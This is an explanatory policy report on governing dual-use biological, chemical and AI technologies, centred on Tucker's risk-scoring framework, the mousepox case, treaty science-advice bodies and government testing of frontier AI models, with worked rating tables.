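# Governing dual-use technologies through structured risk assessment and periodic review

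## What dual-use oversight is and how its stages fit together

A dual-use technology has legitimate uses but can also be deliberately used to cause serious harm. Drug companies and research laboratories use machines that assemble DNA to order, but these machines could also help someone rebuild a virus that no longer exists in nature. Miniature chemical reactors make industrial chemistry safer and cheaper, but they could also let someone hide the production of chemical weapons in a small building. Dual-use oversight means watching for such possibilities, judging how serious they are, and choosing measures that reduce the danger without sacrificing too much of the benefit. Governments share this work with funders, companies, universities, journals and individual scientists. Because technologies change, all of them have to revisit their judgments from time to time.

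Jonathan Tucker, an arms-control scholar at the Monterey Institute of International Studies, led one attempt to turn this work into a procedure. *Double-Edged Innovations* (Tucker 2010), a report for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, derives the procedure from case studies of fourteen emerging biological and chemical technologies. A book followed in 2012.

### Where the definition stops

In *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, Harris, Acton and Lin find an older sense of "dual use" in European and American export rules, where it refers to goods with both civilian and military applications. That definition suits export officials who work from a list of goods. It helps little with a laboratory technique whose worst use might come from a terrorist group or a lone scientist, and writers on biology have mostly defined dual use by the possibility of misuse instead.

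The potential for misuse is too broad a criterion on its own, since almost anything can be used to do harm, including a hammer, to use Tucker's example. A definition that covered every such object would restrict a great deal of useful work without improving safety, while a very narrow one would miss real threats. Tucker therefore limits the analysis to emerging technologies that offer a qualitative or quantitative increase in destructive potential over what is already available. Miniature reactors qualify because they could produce large quantities of toxic chemicals in a facility small enough to conceal. An ordinary fermenter does not, although it can grow a weapon agent as well as a commercial product.

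Tucker excludes standard equipment on the grounds that governments already regulate it as far as they can. But elsewhere in the same volume, Tucker says export controls on such goods are becoming less effective, which weakens this argument. The limit also depends on a baseline that changes over time, so a series of small improvements might each fall short of it but together add up to something serious. Brian Rappert, whose work Tucker cites, argues that assessors should follow a technology's cumulative development and ask how much the increments together raise the potential for misuse. Still, some limit is necessary, and Tucker's at least has assessors ask what someone could do with a technology that they could not do before, which they can answer with evidence.

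In this scheme, the capacity to cause harm is a property of the technology, while misuse depends on the user's intent and on what law and custom forbid at the time. Law and custom have both changed. Tucker notes that during the First World War the Germans considered germ attacks on people immoral but attacks on horses and other draft animals legitimate. States could lawfully develop and stockpile germ weapons until the Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975. A judgment that some use counts as misuse can therefore go out of date, much as a technical assessment can.

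Accidents further complicate oversight. Harris and colleagues point to a University of Maryland proposal that extends oversight to research that might cause harm inadvertently. In a chapter of Tucker's volume, Lori Knowles distinguishes biosafety, which deals with accidental exposure and escape, from biosecurity, which deals with theft, diversion and malicious release.

### Why pathogens are harder to control than fissile material

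Michael Moodie, who reviewed the 2012 book for the Arms Control Association in *Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies*, observes that the nuclear problem has traditionally shaped how policymakers think about proliferation. The nuclear model fits biology poorly. Highly enriched uranium and plutonium do not exist in nature, are difficult and costly to make, and have few civilian applications. They also emit radiation that instruments can detect at a distance. A government can guard and count its stock, and may notice if some goes missing.

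Pathogens have none of these properties. They occur in nature, and hospitals and laboratories have many good reasons to work with them. Because they reproduce, tracking their quantity is of little use, and no instrument can detect them from far away. Tucker adds that the basic methods of enriching uranium had barely changed in several decades, while many areas of biotechnology were advancing exponentially, with discoveries applied very soon after they were made.

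This difficulty applies to knowledge as well as materials. The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), written by a committee under the biologist Gerald Fink, called it futile to imagine that anyone could physically restrict access to dangerous pathogens and techniques as states restrict fissile material. The committee also doubted that anyone could draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable research in advance, in general terms, or by remote observation. Work on weakened live vaccines, for instance, uses many methods that also have offensive applications. The drafters of the Biological Weapons Convention faced the same difficulty. They could not ban the organisms, so they banned agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Compliance depends on purpose, and the treaty provides no inspections to check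 it.

States also cannot rely on punishing an attack afterwards. Harris and colleagues explain that deterrence and reprisal have done much to prevent the use of nuclear weapons, but are less effective when the victim may not be able to identify the attacker.

Biological weapons are still hard to build. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had recruited university scientists and had a great deal of money. Its biological programme still injured nobody, partly because its anthrax was a harmless vaccine strain. But the comparison with uranium shows that guarding a stockpile cannot be the main line of defence, so oversight has to cover the research itself and the people who do it.

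### The mousepox experiment and the 2004 report

An Australian pest-control project became the standard example of how hard that is. The researchers were trying to make a virus that would leave wild mice infertile, so they altered mousepox, a relative of smallpox that is harmless to people. The altered virus killed 60 percent of the mice it infected, even in a genetically resistant strain. It also killed mice that vaccination had fully protected against the original virus. This raised the worry that a similar change to smallpox might make the human vaccine ineffective.

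The researchers consulted colleagues and submitted a paper to the *Journal of Virology* in July 2000. The journal's reviewers and editors raised no concern about misuse, and it published the paper in February 2001, but people outside the journal were alarmed. *New Scientist* prepared an article to coincide with publication, and press attention revived after the anthrax letters of October 2001, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*. Critics called the paper a road map for terrorists, and some thought the journal should have rejected it or at least cut the methods section.

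Accounts differ on why the Australian government let publication go ahead. The Federation of American Scientists reports that officials had no objection because they found no violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* gives a more substantive reason, which is that another group might make the same kind of change to a contagious virus without realizing what could follow, so staying silent also carried a risk. The accounts are compatible, but they describe very different tests. A treaty against weapons does not cover an honest experiment with an alarming result, so finding no violation did little to settle whether the work should be published.

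Fink's committee also supported publication. It argued that the techniques were already in print, that earlier work had made the increase in virulence predictable, and that the paper alerted other scientists to a danger they could now prepare for. This defence holds if a paper gives a new warning but uses a dangerous method that was already known, as seems true of the mousepox case. It would not cover a result whose method was also new.

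Given the project's aims, the committee saw no obvious reason to have stopped it at the outset. The question of misuse became pressing only when the work was complete. More generally, the National Academies, the Research Council's parent body, reported that no national or international review body had the authority or responsibility to assess a proposed experiment's potential for misuse before it began.

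The committee first identified seven classes of "experiments of concern": work that would make a vaccine ineffective, confer resistance to useful drugs, make a pathogen more virulent, make it spread more easily, change the hosts it infects, help it escape detection, or enable its use as a weapon. Local biosafety committees, about 400 of which were registered with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), would review plans for such work first and send difficult cases to a national committee. Scientists and journals would govern themselves at the publication stage. The committee also wanted programmes to educate scientists, better contact between biologists and security agencies, an international forum, and a standing advisory board. The government created the board in 2004. Its charter, as the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research* records, defined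 dual-use biological research as work with a legitimate scientific purpose that someone may misuse to threaten public health or national security.

Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, concluded that the concept had failed to identify clearly which research might need additional scrutiny. An early sign of this problem appeared in the report itself, which examined the most contentious papers of the day, including the mousepox paper. Tucker points out that it did not identify any of them as too sensitive to publish. It was evidently easier to agree that a kind of research deserved a second look than to agree that any particular piece of it should be withheld. American policy has since become stricter about one category of research. *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026), from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness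 office, rules out support for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which enhances a biological agent in ways that make it more dangerous.

### From monitoring to review

Whereas Fink's committee started from experiments, Tucker's team started from whole technologies, and its procedure runs as a cycle. The first step is to monitor research in universities, government and industry for developments that could be misused. Assessors then score each candidate's misuse risk as low, medium or high, based on how accessible the technology is and how easy, harmful and imminent its misuse would be. Technologies that score low go on a watch list, with no further action for the time being.

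A medium or high score leads to a second assessment, of governability, which is how far the technology's properties allow rules and other measures to affect its use. A machine that a few firms make is easier to govern than a technique that any competent laboratory can learn from published papers. Policymakers choose measures only after this step, and they weigh each one against its expense and the benefits it would sacrifice. This order is sensible because without the second score, they would tend to write rules for whatever looked most dangerous, including technologies that rules could not affect.

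Oversight measures range from binding to informal. *Hard law* means binding rules, such as treaties, statutes, licensing requirements and export controls, usually backed by penalties. *Soft law* means voluntary guidelines and self-regulation. For example, companies that make DNA to order agreed among themselves to screen orders for sequences from dangerous pathogens. *Normative measures* use codes of conduct, training and safe channels for whistleblowers to shape what members of a profession expect of themselves and each other.

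These categories blur in practice. The NIH guidelines on genetic engineering grew out of voluntary rules that scientists drew up at a conference at Asilomar, California, in 1975. An institution that takes NIH money for such work must follow them, which makes them close to law, while a private company may adopt them voluntarily as a mark of good practice. Tucker prefers to combine the three kinds of measure, and for the same reason speaks of "governance", which involves scientists, firms and civil society, rather than "governing", which the state does from above.

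The cycle depends on review, although Tucker does not list it as a separate step in his eight-step summary of the procedure. In the surrounding discussion, he describes the ratings as snapshots and asks for periodic reassessment, without naming an interval. In 2010 Tucker rated one technology, the construction of organisms from standardized genetic parts, low on both misuse risk and governability. He also expected kits and manuals to put such work within reach of less skilled people over the next decade, which would raise the risk and reduce the governability further. If nobody revisits the watch list, a technology like this can become dangerous while the measures that might have restrained it stop working. Gerald Epstein, another contributor to the volume, warns that the time for intervening is short and may not exist at all, because at first nobody can judge the risk, and soon afterwards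 the technology is too well established to alter.

### Technologies, projects and policies

"Review" can mean an examination of a technology, a single project or product, or the policy that governs them. Failing to distinguish these meanings causes much confusion.

Tucker's ratings assess what a whole field of technique makes possible, and a rating may stand for several years. Project reviewers consider more narrowly whether a laboratory should do a particular experiment, under what conditions, and whether it should publish the result in full. The biosafety committees of the 2004 scheme review individual projects, and NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announces independent assessments of individual projects. Outside research, the equivalent is a review of a single product before its release.

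Policy review examines the rules themselves. Fink's committee proposed that the new advisory board periodically update the list of experiments of concern. The law already required the health department to review its list of "select agents", the pathogens under special security controls, every two years. Such reviews can loosen rules as well as tighten them. After years without a reported case of disease from a genetically engineered microbe, NIH revised its guidelines several times and eventually exempted nearly all genetic engineering experiments on microbes, except those on certain pathogens.

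Careful oversight at one level does not make up for gaps at another. The seven classes listed in 2004 covered only microbial threats, and the committee expected to have to widen them. Tucker's team later gave a high misuse rating to research on drugs that act on the brain. A biosafety committee could have applied the 2004 list perfectly without ever considering such a project. Conversely, an assessor studying mouse control as a field would have had no reason to predict the mousepox result.

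Artificial intelligence raises the same questions about software, but has some terms of its own. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can run by downloading its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Its developer cannot recall the copies, and in that respect it is more like a microbe than a stock of uranium. *Uplift* is how much a tool improves a person's ability to complete a harmful task, compared with the resources that person already had, which is similar to Tucker's test for a dual-use innovation.

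## Monitoring a technology for new misuse potential

Monitoring is the continuing search for developments that create a potential for misuse or change a potential that assessors have already judged. In Tucker's procedure, it begins before any scoring and continues afterwards. People who monitor have to notice when a technique has changed enough to warrant assessment and report the change to a body that will assess it, which has often proved the harder task. They do not have to work out how dangerous the technique is.

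### Where signals come from

Most research stays private until its owners disclose it, and Tucker notes that when they do so depends on the setting. A company applies for a patent or launches a product, a university group publishes a paper or gives a talk, and a government laboratory declassifies or licenses its work. Hobbyists have no customary point of disclosure. Anyone who reads only papers and patents therefore learns of new technologies late, and Tucker mentions the idea of requiring laboratories to report technologies with dual-use risks before releasing them. The US patent office already has a limited power of this kind, since it reviews applications that bear on national security and can, in exceptional cases, keep an invention secret.

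Papers and patents show that something can be done, but to learn how many people could do it, anyone monitoring a technology also has to follow prices, sales, the arrival of kits and manuals, and the training a user needs. One of Tucker's cases is transcranial magnetic stimulation, which treats depression with magnetic pulses to the brain. So few firms made the machines in 2010 that a government might have been able to track international sales, although it would have struggled to learn how foreign buyers used them.

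Suspicious activity and incidents are another source of information. The verification group VERTIC and King's College London mapped hypothetical routes from acquiring a biological agent to turning it into a weapon, and listed what an outsider could observe along the way. They compared the list with the declarations that states already exchange under the Biological Weapons Convention and found practical gaps, according to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute.

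Lists of warning signs also go out of date. A working group on AI at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, warns in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that automated laboratories and remote access could alter the traditional indicators of weapons work, because they reduce the need for a chemist's practical skill. An investigator who looks for people hiring chemists and buying reactors could miss a group that sends instructions over the internet to a laboratory somebody else runs.

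### From a signal to an assessment

There are far more new developments than anyone can assess, so monitors need a filter. The AI working group's terms of reference, as the OPCW (2026) presents them, include the question "what can be done now that was not possible before?" This is close to Tucker's limit on what counts as a dual-use innovation, and it filters out many developments that make no practical difference. But the answer depends on who is acting. A state weapons programme may have been able to do something for decades before a small group could, and a fall in price or in the skill required can matter as much as a discovery. The question works better if monitors ask it separately for each kind of user.

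A technology that passes the filter goes to the assessors. If it scores low, it stays on the watch list, but Tucker gives no explicit rule for when it should leave the list and return to the assessors.

The 2010 case studies suggest that monitors could build a watch list from the reasons technologies scored low. Five of the fourteen technologies did. Gene therapy scored low partly because nobody yet had the expertise to use viruses to deliver harmful genes to a population, and magnetic stimulation partly because it works on one person at a time. If either reason stopped being true, assessors would need to redo the score. Keeping such a list takes little work, provided that assessors record their reasons for each low score.

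When Tucker surveyed the field, few organizations had a standing duty to monitor technologies for new misuse potential. The US National Academies and Britain's Royal Society assessed technologies on request, and scholars at a handful of universities and think tanks monitored them on their own initiative. The Australia Group, an informal coalition of states that harmonize their export controls, had set up temporary committees on microreactors and gene synthesis. Those committees could act most directly on signs of new misuse potential, because they met to decide whether an item should go on the control lists.

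### The chemical treaty's science board

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board comes closest to permanent monitoring. Tucker considered it weak in 2010, citing uneven expertise and too little travel money to meet regularly, but diplomats now study it as a model. Its 25 members serve in a personal capacity for rotating terms. Speakers at a UNIDIR event in August 2026 recommended that such bodies include dissenting views in their reports, which can be more useful than a forced agreement.

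The board's handling of AI shows how a signal can lead to an assessment. At its 2024 session, the board heard seven outside briefings on subjects including persistent nerve agents, drones, machine learning and laboratory automation (OPCW, 2024). It recommended a temporary working group on AI. The Director-General set one up, and it began work on 1 January 2025 (OPCW, 2025). The group reported in March 2026.

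A group at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) found that AI tools for planning chemical syntheses and predicting toxicity were already changing research, and that people could misuse them to design toxic chemicals with less time and expertise. Automated laboratories were still mostly confined to advanced research centres, but commercial hardware and software were making them easier to run. The group asked for formal monitoring of these laboratories, including regular contact with the developers, periodic technical assessments, and exercises that try out realistic uses. It also wanted the OPCW to develop indicators of AI misuse and share them with member states.

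This is a respectable result, but it came slowly. More than a year and a half passed between the recommendation and the report, and AI developers replaced their leading models several times in that period. The group concluded that "no single, time-limited assessment can remain sufficient", yet its own mandate was time-limited and its advice on what should follow is vague. The group wrote that the OPCW "could" rely on periodic staff assessments, expert meetings, focus groups of the board, or some mixture, but it set no interval for any of them.

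### The biological treaty's missing body

The Biological Weapons Convention has no board to review scientific developments. Tucker reports that, as of 2010, governments instead wrote papers on recent science before each five-yearly review conference, and a small support unit in Geneva merged them into one document. Nicholas Sims, whom Tucker quotes, objected in 2009 that five years between reviews was too long and that nobody had ever considered the material systematically. He wanted an expert forum to review the science every year.

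In 2022 a review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) decided to develop a science mechanism and another for international cooperation. It left the design to a working group that operates by consensus. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) repeats the condition that the group must first make "appropriate recommendations". The InterAcademy Partnership's *BWC Scientific Advisory Body Proof of Concept* (2024) describes a simulation in which scientists discussed what AI could mean for biosecurity and cooperation under the treaty. They did not try to agree on recommendations, the task most likely to divide a real body.

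Negotiators ended 2025 without a final report. They had reached only page 21 of a 29-page draft when the December session closed, according to CBW Events, Richard Guthrie's reporting service on the talks. Its *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Russian delegation described the discussion as a "first reading" of the text, a view the chair firmly rejected.

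A design has nevertheless emerged that combines a Review Group open to every member state with a small Reporting Committee of experts who act as individuals, and allows temporary working groups on particular subjects. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records a compromise on timing in August, under which the Review Group would report to member states every year and each review conference would receive a five-year compilation. This would provide the annual review that Sims requested seventeen years earlier.

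By the end of August, delegations had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 percent of the draft. The talks were less advanced than this figure suggests, because no state has to honour its agreement to any part unless all states accept the whole. The chair had also set aside two of the harder questions: what role consensus would play in the new bodies, and how much control the annual meeting of member states would have over them. If every decision required consensus, one government could keep an awkward subject off the agenda.

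Much of the delay has little to do with science advice, because delegations insist that the science and cooperation mechanisms mirror each other, and a dispute over one holds up both. The hardest dispute is over export controls. Some states want easier access to biological materials and equipment, while others want to keep their right to refuse a sale. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* reports measurable progress on the science mechanism at the August session but describes export controls as still deeply contested. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the process "risks imploding" without an agreement.

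The working group opened its tenth session, the last before its mandate expires, in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five working days to finish. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told it that the convention still lacked a permanent body to assess scientific developments, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The chair has looked for ways to let the 2027 review conference put the decisions into effect at once. If that fails, the mechanism might have to wait until the next conference, in 2032.

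### Watching AI models

People who monitor AI can test the technology itself and run the same test on each new model, which gives them an advantage over people who monitor biology.

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, which President Biden had requested by executive order the year before. The NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open-weight models, but it did not rule out doing so later. It proposed that the government collect evidence on risks and capabilities, evaluate it against thresholds, and act if the results called for it, possibly by restricting access to a model's weights. It also wanted officials to track how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones.

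The delay between closed AI models gaining an ability and open-weight models matching it gives officials time to prepare. If a closed model shows a dangerous ability in January and open-weight models usually catch up in six months, officials have until about July.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which left the proposal without its mandate. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned a Commerce Department centre to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks. It also encouraged developers to release open weights, but set no capability level at which the government would restrict them. Some of the collecting and evaluating therefore continued, but without the commitment to act on the results.

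Britain's AI Security Institute has measured how long open-weight models take to match the cyber abilities of closed models. It found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Biology may follow a different pattern, but this evidence suggests that a monitor who checked only once a year could miss the whole warning period between an ability appearing in closed models and open-weight models matching it.

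The AI Security Institute has tested AI models since November 2023. According to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, it has tested over 30 models and for two years shared the results mainly within government and with AI companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* made the trends public in December 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the report's subjects as cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people. Because one team has followed many models over time, it can see a rate of change that a test of a single model would not reveal.

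In October 2026, the AI Security Institute reported tests of whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If agents can do this reliably, developers gain less by restricting access to a tool, and the paper describing it deserves almost as much attention as the tool's release.

The AI Security Institute has also run into the problem of private research that Tucker described. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it warns that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that risks now appear earlier, while developers are still building a system. Monitoring public releases will not catch these early risks. The institute says it does not seek to impose requirements on developers, so what it learns before a release depends a good deal on their cooperation.

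The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, and experts nominated by more than thirty governments and several international organizations advise on it. The writers review published research and make no policy recommendations. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. In October and November 2025, the team also issued two short "key updates", on capabilities and on safeguards, because it judged that the field was moving too fast for a yearly report. The updates reduce the wait for readers, but the writers still depend on researchers to study a model and publish their findings, so a laboratory that does its own testing can get results sooner.

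Under the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy will convene a new group of officials from several agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. The group is to watch a gap in the policy, which covers proposals to create or modify a dangerous agent designed on a computer but does not prohibit the design work itself unless a foreign "entity of concern" takes part.

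Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* calls the policy's monitoring group a new oversight body. That overstates its role, because the policy gives it the task of monitoring but no power over research. The passage that promises the group names no members, sets no date for a first meeting and requires no report, whereas funding agencies have 180 days to issue their own guidance. Unless someone fills in these details, the group could detect a danger without anyone being obliged to hear about it.

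### Warnings that nobody used

The mousepox result shows how hard it can be to recognize a warning in advance. Tucker notes in a footnote that a paper published in the same journal three years earlier had described how interleukin-4, the immune protein whose gene the Australians inserted, affects the virulence of poxviruses. He concludes that the outcome could have been predicted.

This is a fair criticism of the project, but less fair of monitoring in general. The earlier paper was about immunity to a respiratory virus, and its title reports that interleukin-4 did not inhibit one kind of immune memory. Someone scanning journals for dangerous developments would have had little reason to stop at it. A reviewer who knew that a laboratory planned to put this gene into a poxvirus could have searched for the two terms together and found the paper. Some warnings are recognizable only to someone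 with a particular experiment in mind, so better monitoring of the whole field would not have replaced that search.

The OPCW's board had clear warning about Novichoks, a family of Soviet nerve agents. The chemist Vil Mirzayanov had revealed the programme in the early 1990s and published chemical structures in a 2008 book. Yet the board wrote in its report for the 2013 review conference that it had insufficient information to comment on the agents' existence or properties. In March 2018 attackers used one in Salisbury, England, and member states added Novichoks to the treaty's control lists the following year. The board's caution was scientifically defensible, since it had little beyond one former insider's account, but it failed as monitoring because the lack of information should have led to a request for more.

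Both cases bear on the main objection to early monitoring, which is that the signals are too uncertain to act on. Tucker accepts that a technology can be too immature for anyone to assess its risk, and monitors who raise the alarm at every odd result will soon lose their audience. But not every action is a restriction, and the evidence needed depends on the action. Banning a line of research requires strong evidence because it sacrifices real benefits, while asking a government for data, or having two specialists spend a week on a question, requires much less. The NTIA drew this distinction in 2024 when it declined to restrict open weights and asked for evidence instead. Because officials can go on asking for evidence indefinitely, the NTIA also proposed that they say beforehand which findings would make them act.

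## Scoring the risk of misuse

Once monitoring has identified a technology, assessors have to decide how serious its risk of misuse is. One formula in the literature multiplies the likelihood of an attack by the chance that it succeeds and by the losses it would cause. Tucker cites this formula but does not use it for the case studies. Terrorists have carried out so few biological and chemical attacks that nobody has a sound basis for estimating how likely an attack is or how likely it is to succeed.

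Tucker rates a technology's ease of misuse, accessibility, magnitude of harm and imminence as low, medium or high, then combines the ratings into an overall level of risk. A higher rating always means more concern.

### The four criteria

*Ease of misuse* depends mostly on knowledge. Some of what a laboratory worker knows is explicit and can be written down as a recipe or protocol. The rest is tacit, a skill that people acquire only through practice or by working beside someone who already has it. One person can build up some tacit knowledge by trial and error, but outsiders find it much harder to acquire the kind held by a team of specialists who have learned to work together. A technology that requires a lot of tacit knowledge spreads slowly even if every protocol is published, and it gets a lower rating.

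Experts disagree about how long the need for hands-on skill will remain a barrier to misuse. Kathleen Vogel, who studied the laboratory synthesis of poliovirus, found that the researchers relied on such skill as well as written protocols, and doubts that terrorists could easily repeat the work. Christopher Chyba and Gerald Epstein reply that automation, kits and commercial services are steadily reducing the skill required, which is known as de-skilling. Some synthetic biologists openly pursue de-skilling, an agenda that Mukunda, Oye and Mohr, quoted by Tucker, describe as an "assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge".

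Both sides could be right, because a kit may simplify one step and leave the others as hard as before. Tucker therefore advises assessors to break a route to misuse into steps and multiply the chances of success at each step. But the framework records only one rating for ease of misuse, so a reader cannot tell whether an assessor did this.

*Accessibility* is about whether a non-specialist could get hold of the technology. Assessors consider whether it is on open sale, proprietary or classified, and whether an individual, a group or only a state could afford it. This criterion works less well for insiders because, as Tucker acknowledges, a scientist who already works with a technology could misuse it at very little expense. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a researcher at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, although some people still doubt it.

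*Magnitude of harm* covers deaths and injuries, economic costs, social disruption, lasting psychological trauma, and damage to the treaties against such weapons. It depends on the victims as well as the technology, since an attack does less harm to people who have a vaccine or an antidote. These harms have no common unit, and in practice the number of potential victims counts most. Magnetic brain stimulation therefore rates low on this measure, because Tucker considers its misuse more a human-rights concern than a threat to national security.

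*Imminence* is how quickly someone could exploit the technology in its current state, not a forecast of when an attack will happen. Synthesizing known viruses rates high because laboratories can already do it, while building organisms from standardized parts rated low in 2010 because the field was still immature. This rating is likely to go out of date before the other three.

Tucker averages the four ratings to reach the overall level, without giving them numbers or weights. The report also defines a high rating as meaning that misuse is imminent and could cause large-scale harm, a medium rating as meaning that one of these is true, and a low rating as meaning that neither is. The two rules differ because the average counts all four criteria equally, while the definitions cover only imminence and harm.

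### A worked case: combinatorial chemistry

Tucker wrote the case study of combinatorial chemistry. A traditional organic chemist can make 100 to 200 new compounds a year. Combinatorial chemistry combines chemical building blocks in many ways to produce large collections of related compounds, and high-throughput screening rapidly tests them for biological activity. Together, the two techniques can produce and test tens of thousands of compounds in weeks.

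Drug companies use them mainly to improve compounds that already look promising, and they normally discard anything highly toxic. A weapons programme could look for the toxic ones instead. The German and British militaries set a precedent when they developed nerve agents from compounds that pesticide researchers had discovered by accident.

The ratings and reasons are as follows:

| Criterion | Rating | Reason |
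|---|---|---|
| Ease of misuse | Medium | Designing the system and interpreting its results takes PhD-level expertise |
| Accessibility | High | The equipment is on sale, at a price that a state or a sophisticated terrorist group could pay |
| Magnitude of harm | High | It could help a state programme develop new types of chemical weapon |
| Imminence | High | States can already obtain the technology |
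| Overall | High | |

If low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, the average is 2.75, which is clearly high. But the imminence rating is based on use by a state. In the chapter's text, Tucker calls the risk fairly high for state programmes and low for everyone else. Developing a new agent from scratch would probably take a team of 40 to 60 people, and Tucker concludes that the technology is probably too complex and costly for terrorist organizations. If assessors changed only the imminence rating to low, to reflect use by a terrorist group, the average would fall to 2.25, or medium.

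A policy aimed at states looks different from one aimed at terrorists. Elsewhere in the report, Tucker recommends distinguishing between states, terrorist organizations and lone individuals, but the summary table has a single set of ratings for all of them. Robert Hunt Sprinkle, reviewing *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security* (2013), the book that followed the report, judges that the technologies it covers would be far beyond the reach of a terrorist group without help from a state or a corporation.

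Chemists who met under the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry took a more measured view of combinatorial chemistry. In 2002 they could not rule out its misuse but emphasized the technical obstacles. In 2007 they said the risk was increasing, but added that the danger to the chemical weapons treaty "may not have increased as much as one might fear". A rating of high is consistent with these views but leaves out their qualifications.

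### Ratings for all fourteen technologies

The next table gives the ratings in Tucker's 2010 report. It has fifteen rows because one case study covers both bioregulators and peptide synthesis. Bioregulators are natural substances that control processes in the body, and many of them are peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. The averages are not in the original report and use the same 1-to-3 scale as above.

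| Technology | Ease | Accessibility | Harm | Imminence | Average | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial chemistry and screening | Medium | High | High | High | 2.75 | High |
| Chemical microreactors | Medium | High | High | High | 2.75 | High |
| Synthesis of viral genomes | Medium | High | High | High | 2.75 | High |
| DNA shuffling and directed evolution | High | High | High | Medium | 2.75 | High |
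| Drugs that act on the brain | Low | High | High | High | 2.50 | High |
| Bioregulators | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | 2.25 | Medium |
| Peptide synthesis | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | 2.25 | Medium |
| Protein engineering | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | 1.75 | Medium |
| RNA interference (silencing genes) | Low | Medium | High | Low | 1.75 | Medium |
| Rational vaccine design | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | 1.75 | Medium |
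| Transcranial magnetic stimulation | Medium | High | Low | Low | 1.75 | Low |
| Synthetic biology with standard parts | Low | Medium | Low | Low | 1.25 | Low |
| Gene therapy | Low | Medium | Low | Low | 1.25 | Low |
| Personal genomics | Low | Low | Medium | Low | 1.25 | Low |
| Aerosol vaccines | Low | Medium | Low | Low | 1.25 | Low |

Five technologies score high for risk of misuse, four medium and five low, so the procedure does distinguish between them. Accessibility contributes little to the differences in score, since only personal genomics rates low on it. Most of the technologies were already on sale or in use in ordinary laboratories, and they differ much more in what a user could do with them.

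The case study on aerosol vaccines identifies a potential for mass casualties but rates the magnitude low because the technology offers no particular advantage over existing ways of delivering a biological weapon. The rating measures only the harm that the technology adds, so a low rating does not mean that the technology is harmless.

The average predicts every overall rating except one. Magnetic stimulation averages 1.75, the same as protein engineering, RNA interference and rational vaccine design, but it is rated low overall, while they are rated medium. The written definitions would explain its low rating, because its misuse is rated as neither imminent nor large in scale. But they cannot explain the whole table either, because protein engineering is rated medium overall and personal genomics low, even though their ratings for harm and imminence are identical. Tucker's team most likely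 averaged the ratings and then corrected a result that looked wrong.

The correction was sensible, but the imminence rating for magnetic stimulation is odd. The devices were already on the market, so by Tucker's definition the rating should have been high. The rating in the table is low because the technology could not be used to cause mass casualties, but that is a reason for a low magnitude rating, so the limited harm is counted twice. A high imminence rating would have raised the average to 2.25, the same score as bioregulators, even though the device can affect only one person at a time.

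### What an average can hide

A hypothetical example shows why the team might have needed to override the calculated scores. Technology A is easy to misuse, easy to obtain and available now, but can injure only a few people at a time. Technology B is moderate in all three respects but could kill thousands.

| | Ease | Accessibility | Harm | Imminence | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
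| A | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 2.50 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 2.25 |

A has a higher average than B and, with the cut-offs that fit the 2010 table, A is rated high and B medium. But if A has a 10 percent chance of being misused over the next decade, with ten victims, and B has a 1 percent chance, with 10,000 victims, the expected number of victims is 1 for A and 100 for B. The average ranks A higher because A's three high ratings outweigh its one low rating, even though the low one matters most here.

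Low, medium and high are also ordinal ratings, which give an order but not the distance between levels, so total scores depend on the numbers assigned to each level. Suppose one technology has two high and two low ratings, and another has four medium ratings. If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, both technologies total 8. If high counts as 4 instead, the first scores higher, by 10 to 8. If medium then counts as 3, the second scores higher, by 12 to 10. All three scales keep the ratings in the right order, and Tucker's definitions give no reason to prefer any of them.

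An average can also hide a step that is likely to fail. If a group has a 90 percent chance of success at each of five steps and a 5 percent chance at a sixth, its average chance per step is 76 percent. It must succeed at all six, however, and its chance of doing so is only about 3 percent if the steps are independent. Tucker's advice to multiply the chances avoids this problem within the rating for ease. But that rating is only a quarter of the overall average, so even a severe shortage of skill can lower the total only a little. Drugs that act on the brain, for example, rate low for ease but high overall.

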